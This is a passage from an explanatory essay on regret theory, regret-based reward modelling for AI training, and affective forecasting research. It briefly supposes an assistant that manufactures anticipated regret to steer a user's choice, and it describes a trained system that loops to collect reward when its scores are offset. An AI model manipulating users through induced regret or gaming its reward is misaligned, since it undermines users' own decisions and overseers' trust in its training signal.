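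It applies when people compare what they got with what the other option would have given them in the same state, which they often can't do. Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, give the example of a gambler who bets on black at roulette, sees the ball land on red, and wishes they had played craps. The gambler is thinking of craps in general, not of a particular roll of the dice. When people feel this kind of regret, their preferences can be transitive without following expected utility. Ruth's regret in Bristol is more like the gambler's, because she compares her life there with a general idea of life in Leeds. If her preferences are transitive, a reward model can represent them with one score per option, so regret needn't produce the contradictions in the table.

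### Experiments on anticipated regret

Regret depends heavily on knowing what you missed. If people anticipate regret, their choices should change when they expect to learn how the rejected option turned out. *Consequences of regret aversion* (1996), by the psychologist Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues, tested this with pairs of gambles, one safer and one riskier, that participants found about equally attractive. Everyone expected to learn the result of the gamble they chose. Those who also expected to learn the riskier gamble's result whatever they chose tended to choose the riskier one, which meant they would not learn the result of the gamble they rejected. Those who expected to learn the safer gamble's result whatever they chose leaned towards the safer one. Anticipated regret can therefore lead people to take more risk as well as less.

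*Consequences of Regret Aversion-2* (Zeelenberg and Beattie, 1997) moved from abstract gambles to investments and the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Proposers offered less when they expected to find out the lowest offer the other player would have accepted. This makes sense if they were avoiding regret, because the information could show them that they had been too generous.

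These results support the idea that people anticipate regret, but they don't quite match the 1982 formula, in which the gap counts whether or not anyone learns about it. Bell's 1983 follow-up, *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret*, covers cases where nobody finds out what the rejected option would have brought. The size of the feedback effect is also unclear. Zeelenberg's 1999 review, *Anticipated regret, expected feedback and behavioral decision making*, calls it "profound", but in the wider literature on feedback and risky choice, the effect has often been very small and hasn't consistently gone in one direction.

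The Dutch postcode lottery is the best-known example from outside the laboratory. The organisers draw a postcode, and everyone there who has bought a ticket wins. Residents without a ticket find out that they would have won, possibly from their neighbours. Zeelenberg and Pieters (2004), in *Consequences of regret aversion in real life*, compared it with the national lottery, where people without a ticket never learn whether they missed a prize. Anticipated regret about not playing was related to people's intention to play the postcode lottery, but not the national one. This fits regret theory, but envy could produce a similar pattern, because people who miss out in the postcode lottery live near the winners.

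Other experiments tested for cycles in people's choices. Bikhchandani and Segal (2021) describe one by Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden that used three states with probabilities of 30, 30 and 40 per cent.

| Option | State 1 (30%) | State 2 (30%) | State 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A significant number of participants preferred A to C, C to B and B to A. Regret theory allows this cycle but not the reverse, because it gives the gap of 14 between A and C in the first state more weight than separate gaps of 10 and 4, and the gap of 8 between B and A in the second state more weight than two gaps of 4. Careless mistakes would presumably produce cycles in both directions.

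Starmer and Sugden (1993) then found a problem with evidence of this kind, including their own. People give a payoff more weight when it is listed under two separate events than when it is listed once with the combined probability, which is called event-splitting. B's payoff of 8 takes up two columns when B is compared with A, because A pays different amounts in the first two states, but only one column when B is compared with C. B could therefore look better beside A than beside C because of the layout alone, which would help to produce the same cycle without any regret. In an experiment that separated the two explanations, they found clear event-splitting and much weaker evidence for regret.

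Han Bleichrodt, Alessandra Cillo and Enrico Diecidue (2010) therefore measured the shape of Q directly. They first needed amounts of money evenly spaced in utility. Suppose someone is indifferent between a gamble that pays £20 on heads and £17 on tails and one that pays £28 on heads and £11 on tails. Suppose they are also indifferent between £28 on heads and £17 on tails and £37 on heads and £11 on tails. In both cases the second gamble's gain on heads exactly makes up for its £6 loss on tails, so the step from £20 to £28 must be worth as much to them as the step from £28 to £37. This holds whatever the shape of Q, even if the person's choices form a cycle. With a series of equal steps, the researchers could test whether a gap of several steps counted for more than the same number of single steps combined. It did, even after they controlled for event-splitting, and a second measurement with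 different gambles gave similar results.

So large regrets seem to weigh more than small ones, although the cycles are weaker evidence for this than they first appeared. The cycles may also be less common in important decisions. Bikhchandani and Segal (2021) argue that people might find a gap of 8 significant but not gaps of 4, whereas nobody would think £4,000 insignificant beside £8,000, and people think harder about large sums. They don't extend this argument to the Allais puzzle, where the thought of walking away with nothing becomes worse as the sums grow.

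### A value or a distortion?

Loomes and Sugden argued that if people really feel regret, it is rational for them to consistently take it into account when they choose. Someone who pays £1 to avoid an evening of regret gets something for the money, as does someone who pays for a more comfortable seat. Zeelenberg (1999) similarly argues that the question of rationality applies to what people do with their regret, not to the feeling itself. A developer who tried to remove regret from people's choices would be attempting the preference purification that Sugden later criticised with Infante and Lecouteux, because the developer would need a view of what people would want if they didn't mind being wrong.

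One reason to remove the influence of anticipated regret is that it can lose people money. Suppose someone chooses between B and the reduced A 300 times, and each state comes up 100 times. Choosing A every time earns £5,700, while choosing B every time earns £6,000. The person who chooses A earns £11 less than they could have in 200 of the rounds, and gives up £300 overall to avoid 100 larger disappointments of £19. Some people might accept that trade if they saw it laid out, but many would probably be surprised to learn that they had made it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often changed their choices when shown that they had broken transitivity or the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and regret can lead people to break both. People also may not feel the regret they expect, which a later section discusses.

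Another objection is that other people can create regret. The postcode lottery sells tickets partly by making sure that people who don't buy one find out what they missed. An assistant could do something similar by telling Ruth that she will always wonder about Bristol. If she goes for that reason, the assistant has partly caused her choice, and a reward model trained on choices like hers would give the tactic a high score.

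I would not settle this the same way for every regret.

When Ruth moved to be with her father in his last year, she may have thought that she would never forgive herself for staying away. But she would have gone even if a pill could have guaranteed that she would feel no regret, because the regret she expected came from caring about him. Someone who buys a postcode lottery ticket only to avoid hearing that they missed out would presumably take the pill and skip the ticket. Ruth's anticipated regret is evidence of what she values, and an assistant that ignored it would advise her badly. The ticket buyer's regret would be unpleasant, but it doesn't show that the ticket is worth having, and a sensible friend might just suggest not looking up the winning postcode.

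Developers could use Zeelenberg's design to estimate roughly how much labellers' preferences depend on whether the user will learn how the rejected option turned out. One group of labellers would compare two pieces of advice for someone who will find out, and another group would compare the same advice for someone who never will. Any difference between the groups' answers would provide the estimate. The answers should be much the same for advice about visiting a dying father, but would probably differ for advice about lottery tickets.

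## Reward models that read a comparison as a judgement of regret

Labellers in an experiment like that would still only be choosing one piece of advice over another, and the developer would have to decide what each choice means. Since 2022, some machine-learning researchers have argued that developers usually misinterpret these choices, and that a person who prefers A to B is judging which involves less regret. They mean algorithmic regret, which doesn't require anyone to feel an emotion. Their approach changes the formula that connects choices to a score, but labellers still compare the same two options in the same way.

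### Two formulas for the same choice

The argument began with tasks that take many steps, such as steering a vehicle. Labellers watch two short clips of behaviour and pick the better one, and the developer fits a model that gives every step a reward. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher total, which researchers call its partial return:

P(1 over 2) = logistic(total reward in clip 1 − total reward in clip 2)

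Here logistic is the curve that the Bradley–Terry formula uses to turn a gap into a probability.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that the total leaves out where a clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other clip, a car escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher total because the scrape is penalised and the first car hasn't hit anything yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

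Their alternative starts from the value of a situation, V\*, which is the total reward someone can expect from there on if they act as well as possible. Q\* is the total they can expect if they take a particular action now and act as well as possible afterwards. The optimal advantage of an action is the difference between the two:

A\*(situation, action) = Q\*(situation, action) − V\*(situation)

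The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Adding up the advantages of all the actions in a clip and reversing the sign gives the clip's regret, and the new formula is:

P(1 over 2) = logistic(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

Suppose a player has to reach a goal on a grid, and each step gives a reward of −1. Two clips start six steps from the goal. In the first, the player takes two steps away from it, and in the second, two steps towards it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual formula gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred.

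The regret formula distinguishes the two clips. At the start V\* is −6. The first step away gives a reward of −1 and leaves the player seven steps from the goal, so its Q\* is −8 and its advantage is −2. The second step away also has an advantage of −2, so the first clip's regret is 4. Each step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, so the second clip has no regret. The formula therefore gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or about 0.98, that the second clip is preferred.

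Regret in this sense differs from regret in Loomes and Sugden's theory, which compares each option with the one the person turned down and gives large gaps extra weight. Here each clip gets a single number, its distance from the best available behaviour, so preferences can't be circular.

Luck also doesn't affect this measure of regret, because Q\* is an average over everything that might happen after an action. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has the same regret as someone who buys one and loses, so a labeller who judged this way would have no outcome bias. A second version of the formula does count luck, because it compares V\* at the start of the clip with the reward the clip actually earned plus V\* at the end. The two versions give the same answer when nothing in the task is random.

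### What the comparisons could reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose according to regret, and a developer has infinitely many comparisons of every possible pair of clips, the fitted reward function will have the same best policies as the true one. Comparisons based on total reward don't guarantee this.

One of their counterexamples is a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with even chances of winning a prize or losing 10. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so the safe option is better. A labeller who always picks the higher total will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the comparisons don't reveal whether to gamble. A labeller who judges by regret will rank both gambling clips above the safe one when the prize is 11, and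 below it when the prize is 9.

That problem eases if labellers are inconsistent in the right way, because how often they pick each clip then shows how large the gaps are. Another problem remains even then. Adding 2 to the reward for every step on the grid changes it from −1 to +1. Clips of equal length all gain the same amount, so the comparisons stay the same, but the best policy is now to wander about and never reach the goal. The regret of each clip would change, since walking towards the goal would now be a mistake.

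The theorem assumes a labeller who can see the true regret of every clip, and it guarantees the right behaviour only in the environment where people made the comparisons. Two reward functions can lead to the same route on one map and different routes on another, so a developer could know what people want done in one setting without knowing what they value about it.

### The delivery van

To find out which formula describes real people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a delivery van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move costs money for fuel. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, a coin adds $1 and a roadblock subtracts $1. After practising, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers dropped 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 who at some point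 preferred hitting a sheep, which left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons.

They scored each formula by its average penalty, where guessing at random gives 0.69. The usual formula scored 0.62 and the regret formula 0.57. This means the usual formula gave people's actual choices roughly a 54 per cent chance, and the regret formula roughly 57 per cent. Regret fits better, but neither formula predicts individual choices very well.

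The difference mattered more when the researchers used the comparisons to train a van. The regret formula produced near-perfect driving more often when there were fewer than about 90 comparisons, and both formulas always produced it with about 180 or more. However, the researchers had collected 375 of the comparisons to help the usual formula, which had done worse than random driving without them.

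This is good evidence that people look beyond the end of a clip, but weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. Nothing in the game was random, so the results can't show whether people forgive an unlucky decision. The participants had also been told what everything was worth and could see the whole map, while someone comparing two answers about Bristol has neither advantage.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

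If people judge by regret, a developer who uses the standard formula is fitting the optimal advantage and treating it as a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that this does no harm when the fit is perfect. The best action in every situation scores 0 and everything else scores less, so a system that maximises its total score will take the best action each time. It will also learn faster, because each score already takes the future into account.

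Fitted scores are imperfect in practice, and comparisons of equal-length clips can't show whether every step's score is off by the same amount. On the grid, a step towards the goal should score 0 and a step away −2. If the fitted scores are all 2 too high, they become 2 and 0. A system that takes the highest-scoring step still walks to the goal, but one that maximises its total score can step away and back forever, earning 2 for each round trip.

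Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grids. The two ways of using the scores led to different performance in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total. Showing the system steps after the task ended, each with a reward of zero, moved the scores towards the right zero point but didn't fully correct them.

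### Does language-model training already use regret?

Most fine-tuning of chatbots treats each answer as a separate task, without considering its effect on the rest of the conversation. If the reward model's score is a reward for that answer alone, this makes sense only when the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, is zero. Knox and colleagues point out that developers adopted this assumption without explaining it.

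Reading the score as an optimal advantage removes the need for the assumption. The advantage of an answer already includes what is likely to follow from it, so picking the highest-scoring answer is right at every turn. The code stays the same. In the short talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox (2023) suggested that the method works so well because annotators give regret-based preferences and engineers apply the regret model without knowing it.

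Suppose a reward model gives the warm answer about Bristol a score of 2 and the drier one a score of 1. The scores are usually read to mean that labellers found the warm answer one unit better in itself. Knox reads them to mean that labellers judged the warm answer one unit closer in value to the best answer the assistant could have given, counting everything that follows.

The regret interpretation assumes a lot about how people make a quick choice between two answers. Knox's evidence that people judge this way comes from the delivery van task, not from people rating chatbots. Both interpretations produce the same assistant, so its behaviour can't show which is right. The simulated shop that Liang and colleagues built also counts against the strong claim that raters judge each answer by its true advantage. If the raters there had done so, training on their ratings would not have left customers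 worse off. They may have tried to judge consequences and failed.

How a developer interprets comparisons matters in practice when people compare longer stretches of conversation. With a discount factor of zero, the usual formula would leave out every answer after the first. The regret formula would include them all, but to fit it, a developer has to estimate the best possible continuation of each conversation and update that estimate whenever the scores change. This is manageable on a ten-by-ten grid but much harder for open-ended conversation.

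### Getting people to judge as the formula assumes

Developers could try to change how people judge instead of changing the formula to match people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with versions of the van game.

In the first experiment, the researchers showed one group of participants each clip's total reward and another group its regret. Both groups' choices shifted clearly towards the measure they were shown, although nobody had told them to use it. This was only a demonstration, since a developer who could calculate those numbers wouldn't need labellers. In the second experiment, the researchers trained groups of ten people to work out either the total or the regret, and both groups' choices again shifted clearly towards the measure they had been taught.

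The third method changed only the question, using three groups of nine people. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes produced a small shift towards total reward. The question about decision-making produced a smaller shift towards regret that could have been due to chance.

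Training in regret also did not carry over to a new game about a spaceship. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out, and the trained participants reported more trouble concentrating. People without any training were already fairly close to the regret formula, so they also had less room to improve.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods don't change what people value, only how they use those values to make a comparison. This is plausible in the game, because the participants had learned the value of everything before they started, but it is harder to check outside the game.

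I think changing the question is the easiest change to defend as better measurement. "Which do you prefer?" is ambiguous, and two labellers who agree about everything may answer it differently because one is judging the decision and the other the result. Asking specifically about one of these makes the answers easier to interpret. A developer could also ask both questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where judging by total reward shows that winning is better than losing, and judging by regret shows that buying the ticket was a bad idea.

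Training people until their answers fit a formula is closer to steering. The polite guest who won't take the last apple has a reason that a simple formula may leave out, and once the guest has learned to apply the formula, their choices will no longer reveal that reason. A better fit also doesn't prove better measurement. In the second experiment, people trained to judge by total reward followed that formula much more closely than the control group, but the reward functions that the researchers learned from their choices led to worse driving. The researchers attribute this to information that such comparisons leave out even when people make them perfectly. A fairer test of an interface would check whether the resulting system serves people better by some standard other than the formula.

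### Regret-based Preference Optimization

The most direct attempt to bring this idea to language models is Regret-based Preference Optimization, or RePO, which Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, introduced. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), the standard way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score depends on how much more likely the model in training is to write it than the model the developers started with. RePO adds a term for what comes next. The regret of each step in an answer is:

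regret = −α × [log(π(step) / π₀(step)) − D]

Here π(step) is the probability that the model in training gives to the step, π₀(step) is the starting model's probability, and α is a constant. D measures how far the model that wrote the answer departs, after that step, from what the model in training would write. A sensible first line in a maths solution therefore scores worse if the model in training would be unlikely to write the lines that follow it. Training then adjusts the model so that the preferred answer has less regret than the rejected one, using the same logistic curve as before. If the developers don't know which model wrote an answer, a simpler version estimates D from the text alone.

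Kim and colleagues compared RePO with several other methods on small Qwen models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The strongest of the other methods was KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each answer and uses a formula from psychological research on gains and losses.

| Test | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat), smaller model | 23.9% | 34.7% | 36.6% |
| Arena-Hard (chat), smaller model | 23.4% | 30.4% | 27.1% |
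| Arena-Hard (chat), larger model | 44.5% | 63.9% | 60.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths), smaller model | 76.1% | 79.4% | 79.3% |
| GSM8K (school maths), larger model | 87.7% | 91.7% | 89.4% |

The maths figures are averages over five runs. RePO beats DPO in every row, but KTO, which doesn't use regret, matches or beats RePO in most of them. For the maths tests, Kim and colleagues tuned the training settings only for RePO, settling on a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. This may account for some of RePO's lead over DPO.

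RePO is a useful training method, but the experiments don't support the claim that it captures how people judge. The conference abstract mentions "human-annotated preference datasets", but the paper's appendix describes machine-generated labels. For the chat data, GPT-5-mini scored each answer out of five, and the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one. It was told to evaluate each text separately, so it wasn't asked to compare an answer with what might have been written instead. For the maths data, a program checked the final answers. Other language models then judged the chat results.

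Kim and colleagues also argue that people are pessimistic about unfinished reasoning, and that RePO has this tendency built in. To test this, they cut the endings off correct maths solutions and added the shortened versions to the training data as rejected answers. On GSM8K, this raised DPO's score with the smaller model from 72.6 to 77.7 per cent and left RePO's almost unchanged at about 80. This may be because RePO doesn't need the extra examples. But the paper's main results give DPO 77.3 per cent on the same test without them, and if that figure is right, the examples barely helped DPO either. The experiment also involved no people, so it doesn't show whether they share the tendency.

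RePO calculates its "regret" from the probabilities of language models. The result might resemble what people feel or judge, but checking that would require asking them.

### The judge still has to see ahead

The two formulas agree when both clips start in the same place, run until the task is over, and involve no chance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on this when it simulates labellers by comparing whole attempts at a task and preferring the one with the higher total reward. So the regret formula helps most when a clip ends before its consequences appear and the person judging it has to infer them.

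*SP3O* (2026), which proposes a compromise between the two formulas, identifies the regret model's main assumption as being that evaluators know or can estimate the advantage of each action. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this will be less true where people have less expertise. If a labeller is wrong about what will happen, the regret formula treats the error as part of what the labeller wants.

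Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, try to separate people's goals from their beliefs. In their formula, a person values a clip by adding the reward in it to the future reward they expect after it, whether or not that expectation is correct. They show that if people choose this way, a system can infer their goals whatever their beliefs. As a simple illustration, when two clips end in the same situation, the expected future reward is the same for both and cancels out, so the choice depends only on the rewards inside the clips.

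Two answers to Ruth's question end in different situations, since one may send her to Bristol and the other may keep her in Leeds. To judge their regret, a labeller would need to know how she would get on in each city and how well she could have done with the best advice available. A labeller who doesn't foresee the long commute or the manager she can't stand will underestimate the regret of the warm answer. Collecting more comparisons won't help if other labellers make the same mistake, and the data doesn't include Ruth's own verdict at six months.

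## How accurately people predict their reactions

A labeller who foresaw the long commute and the difficult manager would still have to guess how Ruth would feel about them, as Ruth herself had to before she moved. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested such guesses, called affective forecasts, by asking people how an event will make them feel and then asking how they feel afterwards. If people forecast their feelings accurately, their choices can already take those feelings into account, and asking again after the event would add little. If their forecasts are inaccurate, a reward model trained on their reactions can learn things from them that it couldn't learn from comparisons.

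### From an imagined event to a predicted feeling

To forecast how she will feel in Bristol, Ruth first pictures living there, using memories of earlier moves and the details that come to mind most easily. She then predicts what she will feel, such as excitement or loneliness, how strongly, and for how long.

People usually predict correctly what kind of feeling an outcome will bring. For example, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) point out that people know a root beer will be more pleasant than a root canal. People have more trouble predicting how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last. They sometimes underestimate their reactions, especially when they are calm or satisfied, so shoppers who have just eaten don't expect to want ice cream later in the week as much as they will. More often, people overestimate their reactions, which psychologists call the impact bias.

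One proposed cause of prediction errors is focalism, concentrating on a single event and forgetting what else will be going on. *Accuracy and artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes a study in which college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. When the researchers had fans consider what else they would be doing that week, the error shrank but didn't disappear.

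The other main cause is that people overlook their capacity to cope. They are good at finding reasons why a bad outcome wasn't so bad, but they don't expect to find them. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) describes an experiment in which people received an unflattering personality assessment from either a computer or a clinician. The assessment upset them less when it came from the computer, presumably because it was easier to dismiss. People who only imagined the assessment expected to be equally upset in both cases.

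### Errors of size and errors of ranking

An exaggerated forecast doesn't have to lead to a bad choice. Suppose Ruth would feel 2 points above neutral in Bristol and 3 in Leeds, and she chooses the city where she expects to feel better.

| Option | What she would feel | Forecast that doubles both feelings | Forecast that doubles only Bristol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | +2 | +4 | +4 |
| Leeds | +3 | +6 | +3 |
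| Her choice | Leeds | Leeds | Bristol |

If she expects both feelings to be twice as strong as they turn out to be, she is wrong about how happy she will be but still picks the right city. She picks the wrong one if she overestimates only her feeling about Bristol that much. She could easily do this, because she knows what an ordinary day in Leeds is like, but when she imagines Bristol she thinks of the harbour and a new job.

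In general, suppose her forecast for each option is k times the feeling plus a constant c, with the same positive k and the same c for every option. The constant cancels when she compares two options:

forecast(A) − forecast(B) = k × (feeling(A) − feeling(B))

The two gaps always have the same sign, so the ranking survives. It can reverse only if k or c differs between options.

The same is true of a reward model fitted to choices like hers. If people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula and their forecasts are accurate, the gap of 1 in Leeds's favour leads 73 per cent to pick Leeds. If their forecasts double both feelings, the gap becomes 2 and 88 per cent pick Leeds. The model then overstates how much better Leeds is, but an assistant trained on it would still recommend Leeds. With the uneven error, 73 per cent pick Bristol, and the model wrongly learns that Bristol is better, although the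 data look just as orderly.

Some real forecasts seem to inflate one option in this way. *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2020) used surveys that followed the same people over time to compare home buyers' forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years with what they later reported. Moving into a home of their own was associated with higher satisfaction, but the long-term gain was smaller than buyers had expected. Since they were right that buying would help, the error would not harm someone with nothing else to spend the money on, but it could mislead someone choosing between a house and, say, a shorter working week.

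### The housing lottery

Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert (2003) studied forecasts at an American university that assigned students to dormitories at random. Students predicted how happy they would be in each building, and the researchers compared those predictions with how happy residents later were. Students had overestimated how happy they would be in the desirable buildings and how miserable they would be in the undesirable ones. Levine and colleagues calculate that the average error was large, at about one standard deviation in each of the two experiments, or about as much as individual students typically differ from one another.

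The reason for the students' error is more worrying for pairwise comparisons than its size. When asked directly, the students correctly said that a building's social life would matter more to their happiness than its location or rooms. But when they forecast their happiness in particular buildings, they gave far more weight to the physical features. Dunn and colleagues attributed this partly to what they call an isolation effect. The students focused on what set the buildings apart, and location and rooms varied a lot between buildings while social life varied only a little.

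Ignoring a feature that differs only slightly between two options can reverse their ranking if the feature matters a great deal. Features that are exactly the same in both can be ignored safely because they cancel out. A student might prefer a handsome building near the centre to a plain one further out, even though the people in the plain one are a bit friendlier and that would have made more difference by November. Labellers see two options side by side, which probably makes this error more likely. A student who has lived in one building for a year has experienced all its features, including those that don't distinguish it from the others.

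### Choices that people can undo

Gilbert and Ebert found a ranking error more directly. They recruited 64 Harvard students for a free photography course, in which each student took 12 pictures that meant something to them and printed two. The teacher then asked each student to give up one print, supposedly for the project's files in England. Half could swap the prints over the next few days, and the other half had to make a final choice on the spot. Some students predicted how much they would like the print they kept, and others made the choice and reported how much they liked the print two and nine days later.

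Students who could swap their prints liked them less than students who couldn't, though the forecasters had expected the chance to swap to make no difference. When the researchers described both arrangements to people in a later experiment with art posters, most said they would rather have the chance to change their minds, even though that arrangement tended to leave people less satisfied.

Gilbert and Ebert argue that people start to make the best of an outcome once they are stuck with it. For example, a buyer who can't return a tiny sports car decides that it feels like a space capsule, while one who can return it keeps wondering whether it is too small. Because people don't foresee this, they predict their satisfaction about right when they can change the outcome but underestimate it when they can't.

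A developer should be careful with this result. The right to change your mind is valuable when you may learn something, and the student had little left to learn about two photographs they had taken and printed. A reward model trained only on satisfaction might lead an assistant to recommend that Ruth sign a three-year lease in Bristol with no break clause, since tenants who can't leave come to accept the flat. That would be poor advice for tenants whose employers go out of business. People may also value the freedom to leave even if it makes them a little less content.

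The error may also be uneven between losses and gains. Most people turn down a coin toss unless they could win about twice as much as they could lose, and the usual explanation is that losses hurt more than equal gains please. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues found in *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error* that this difference was larger in people's forecasts than in what they felt. Participants expected to dwell on losses more than they did, and underestimated how readily they would explain them away. If that holds generally, people turn down many small gambles that would have left them happier on average, and a reward model fitted to their choices would reproduce their caution. This doesn't mean an assistant should tell Ruth to gamble her savings, because losing them would also leave her unable to pay the rent.

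### Mispredicted regret

Regret theory assumes that people choose partly to avoid regret, which makes sense only if they would otherwise have felt it. Daniel Gilbert, Carey Morewedge, Jane Risen and Timothy Wilson tested this in four studies for *Looking forward to looking backward* (2004). In the first, students arranged household products by price in two ways and, hoping to win a prize, picked the arrangement they thought was right. Some imagined or learned that they had narrowly missed because the arrangement they rejected was correct. Others imagined or learned that both were wrong. The students expected to feel much more regret after a near miss than after a clear loss, but those who narrowly lost did not.

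The other three studies took place in the subway. Passengers expected to feel more regret and blame themselves more if they missed a train by a little than by a lot, and they overestimated the difference. Levine and colleagues estimated the error at about 0.7 standard deviations in the contest and 0.8 in the first subway study. Gilbert and his co-authors concluded that people who pay to avoid regret may be "buying emotional insurance that they do not actually need".

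When people pay to avoid regret, overestimating its size can make them rank their options wrongly. Suppose Ruth would pay £20 to avoid the regret she expects from a near miss, but only £8 to avoid the regret she would really feel. If ruling out a near miss costs £15, she will pay £7 more than it is worth to her. This can happen even if she exaggerates every regret by the same proportion, because she doesn't exaggerate the £15. In regret theory, this means her choices reflect a larger Q than her later feelings would justify.

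Other researchers have had mixed results. Dohke and Murata (2009) replicated the overestimate in Japan with a quiz, measuring regret immediately and again ten minutes later. Nick Sevdalis and Nigel Harvey (2007), in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, found that people overpredicted their regret after an unexpected failure in a negotiation. But they also found that students who got better marks than expected overpredicted their rejoicing and, if anything, slightly underpredicted their regret.

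In *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008) suspected that the consolation prize offered in the 2004 contest had reduced the losers' regret. They ran a similar contest without one and got the opposite result. People who lost narrowly marked their regret at 146 on a 225-millimetre line, while people who imagined losing narrowly marked it at 104. The losers were also more cautious in a card game afterwards. When offered the chance to turn over one more card for a dollar, at the risk of losing their winnings, 78 per cent of the losers declined, compared with 33 per cent of those who had only imagined losing.

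The reversal is less certain than those numbers make it look. The researchers left out 12 of the 30 people who lost narrowly, because these 12 suspected the game was rigged or doubted they would be paid. They had reported much less regret, 95 on average, and including them would lower the group's average to about 125 and roughly halve the gap. Still, the contest doesn't show that people exaggerate regret when nothing consoles them, and Ruth had no consolation when her firm lost its biggest client. I don't think a developer could safely reduce people's predictions of regret by a fixed percentage.

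### How much of the bias comes from the question

In a typical forecasting study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some days later. After the event, they ask people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues argue that people interpret these as different questions. In their view, someone who has just imagined losing an election takes the forecasting question to be about the election, but answers the later question about life as a whole. Focalism is a separate error, in which people understand the question but expect the event to dominate their mood.

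To test this, Levine and colleagues surveyed American undergraduates three weeks before the 2008 presidential election and again within three days after it. They analysed responses from 394 students who had preferred Barack Obama or John McCain. McCain supporters predicted that their happiness would be about 3 out of 9 if Obama won. Those who later rated their general happiness were 1.4 standard deviations happier than predicted, while those who rated their happiness about Obama's victory were almost exactly as unhappy as predicted. Obama supporters overestimated their general happiness and slightly underestimated their happiness about the result.

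In a second study, 200 students answered a forecasting question and then explained how they had understood it. At least three-quarters of those who had predicted their happiness "in general" took the question to mean how they would feel about the election.

Results were similar for an exam. Students who did worse than they had hoped had predicted that their general happiness would be 4.4 out of 9, but they later reported 6.4. A second group first answered questions about how they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. This made it clear that the next question was about their general happiness and not the grade, and their error was only about 0.6 points, compared with about 2 in the first group. They also predicted that they would rate their feelings about the grade 4.3, and later rated them 4.0.

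Levine and colleagues then pooled 84 studies, with 9,870 participants in total. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert replied that this analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified or miscoded others, and included experiments designed to reduce the bias. The table gives the average overestimate in standard deviations, along with Wilson and Gilbert's recalculated figures.

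| What researchers asked people to report | Levine and colleagues | Wilson and Gilbert |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general, after a delay | 0.80 | – |
| Feelings in general, immediately | 0.16 | – |
| Feelings about the event, after a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Feelings about the event, immediately | −0.01 | 0.50 (0.35 without disputed studies) |

Part of the dispute was over what counts as a delay. Wilson and Gilbert thought it absurd to say that people had stopped thinking about an event after two minutes. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) responded with an experiment in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. People who read a summary of an article about a child's death predicted how bad the full article would make them feel, giving a rating of 4.9 out of 9. People who read the full article and rated their feelings at once reported 4.3, which was not reliably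 different. Others did something else before rating their feelings. Those who answered a few questions about how well written the article was reported 3.4, and those who watched a neutral two-minute video reported 2.9.

The averages for feelings about the event rest on only seven studies in each row, so a few coding decisions can change them a lot. The election and exam studies are better evidence because they changed the question and kept the event the same. They give good reason to think that people can predict quite well how they will feel about something when they think of it. But even when the question was clear, people still overestimated how much a bad grade would affect their general mood, so wording doesn't explain all of the bias.

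Which forecast matters for Ruth depends on what she wants to know. If she wants to know whether her days will be happier in Bristol, the relevant forecast is of her general mood, and she is likely to overestimate how much the move will change it. But general mood can leave out what people care about most. Levine and colleagues give the example of parents who, years after a child's death, feel extreme distress only when they think of it. Their mood on most days may be much as it was before the death, but that doesn't mean the death mattered little to them.

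### Ranking people and ranking options

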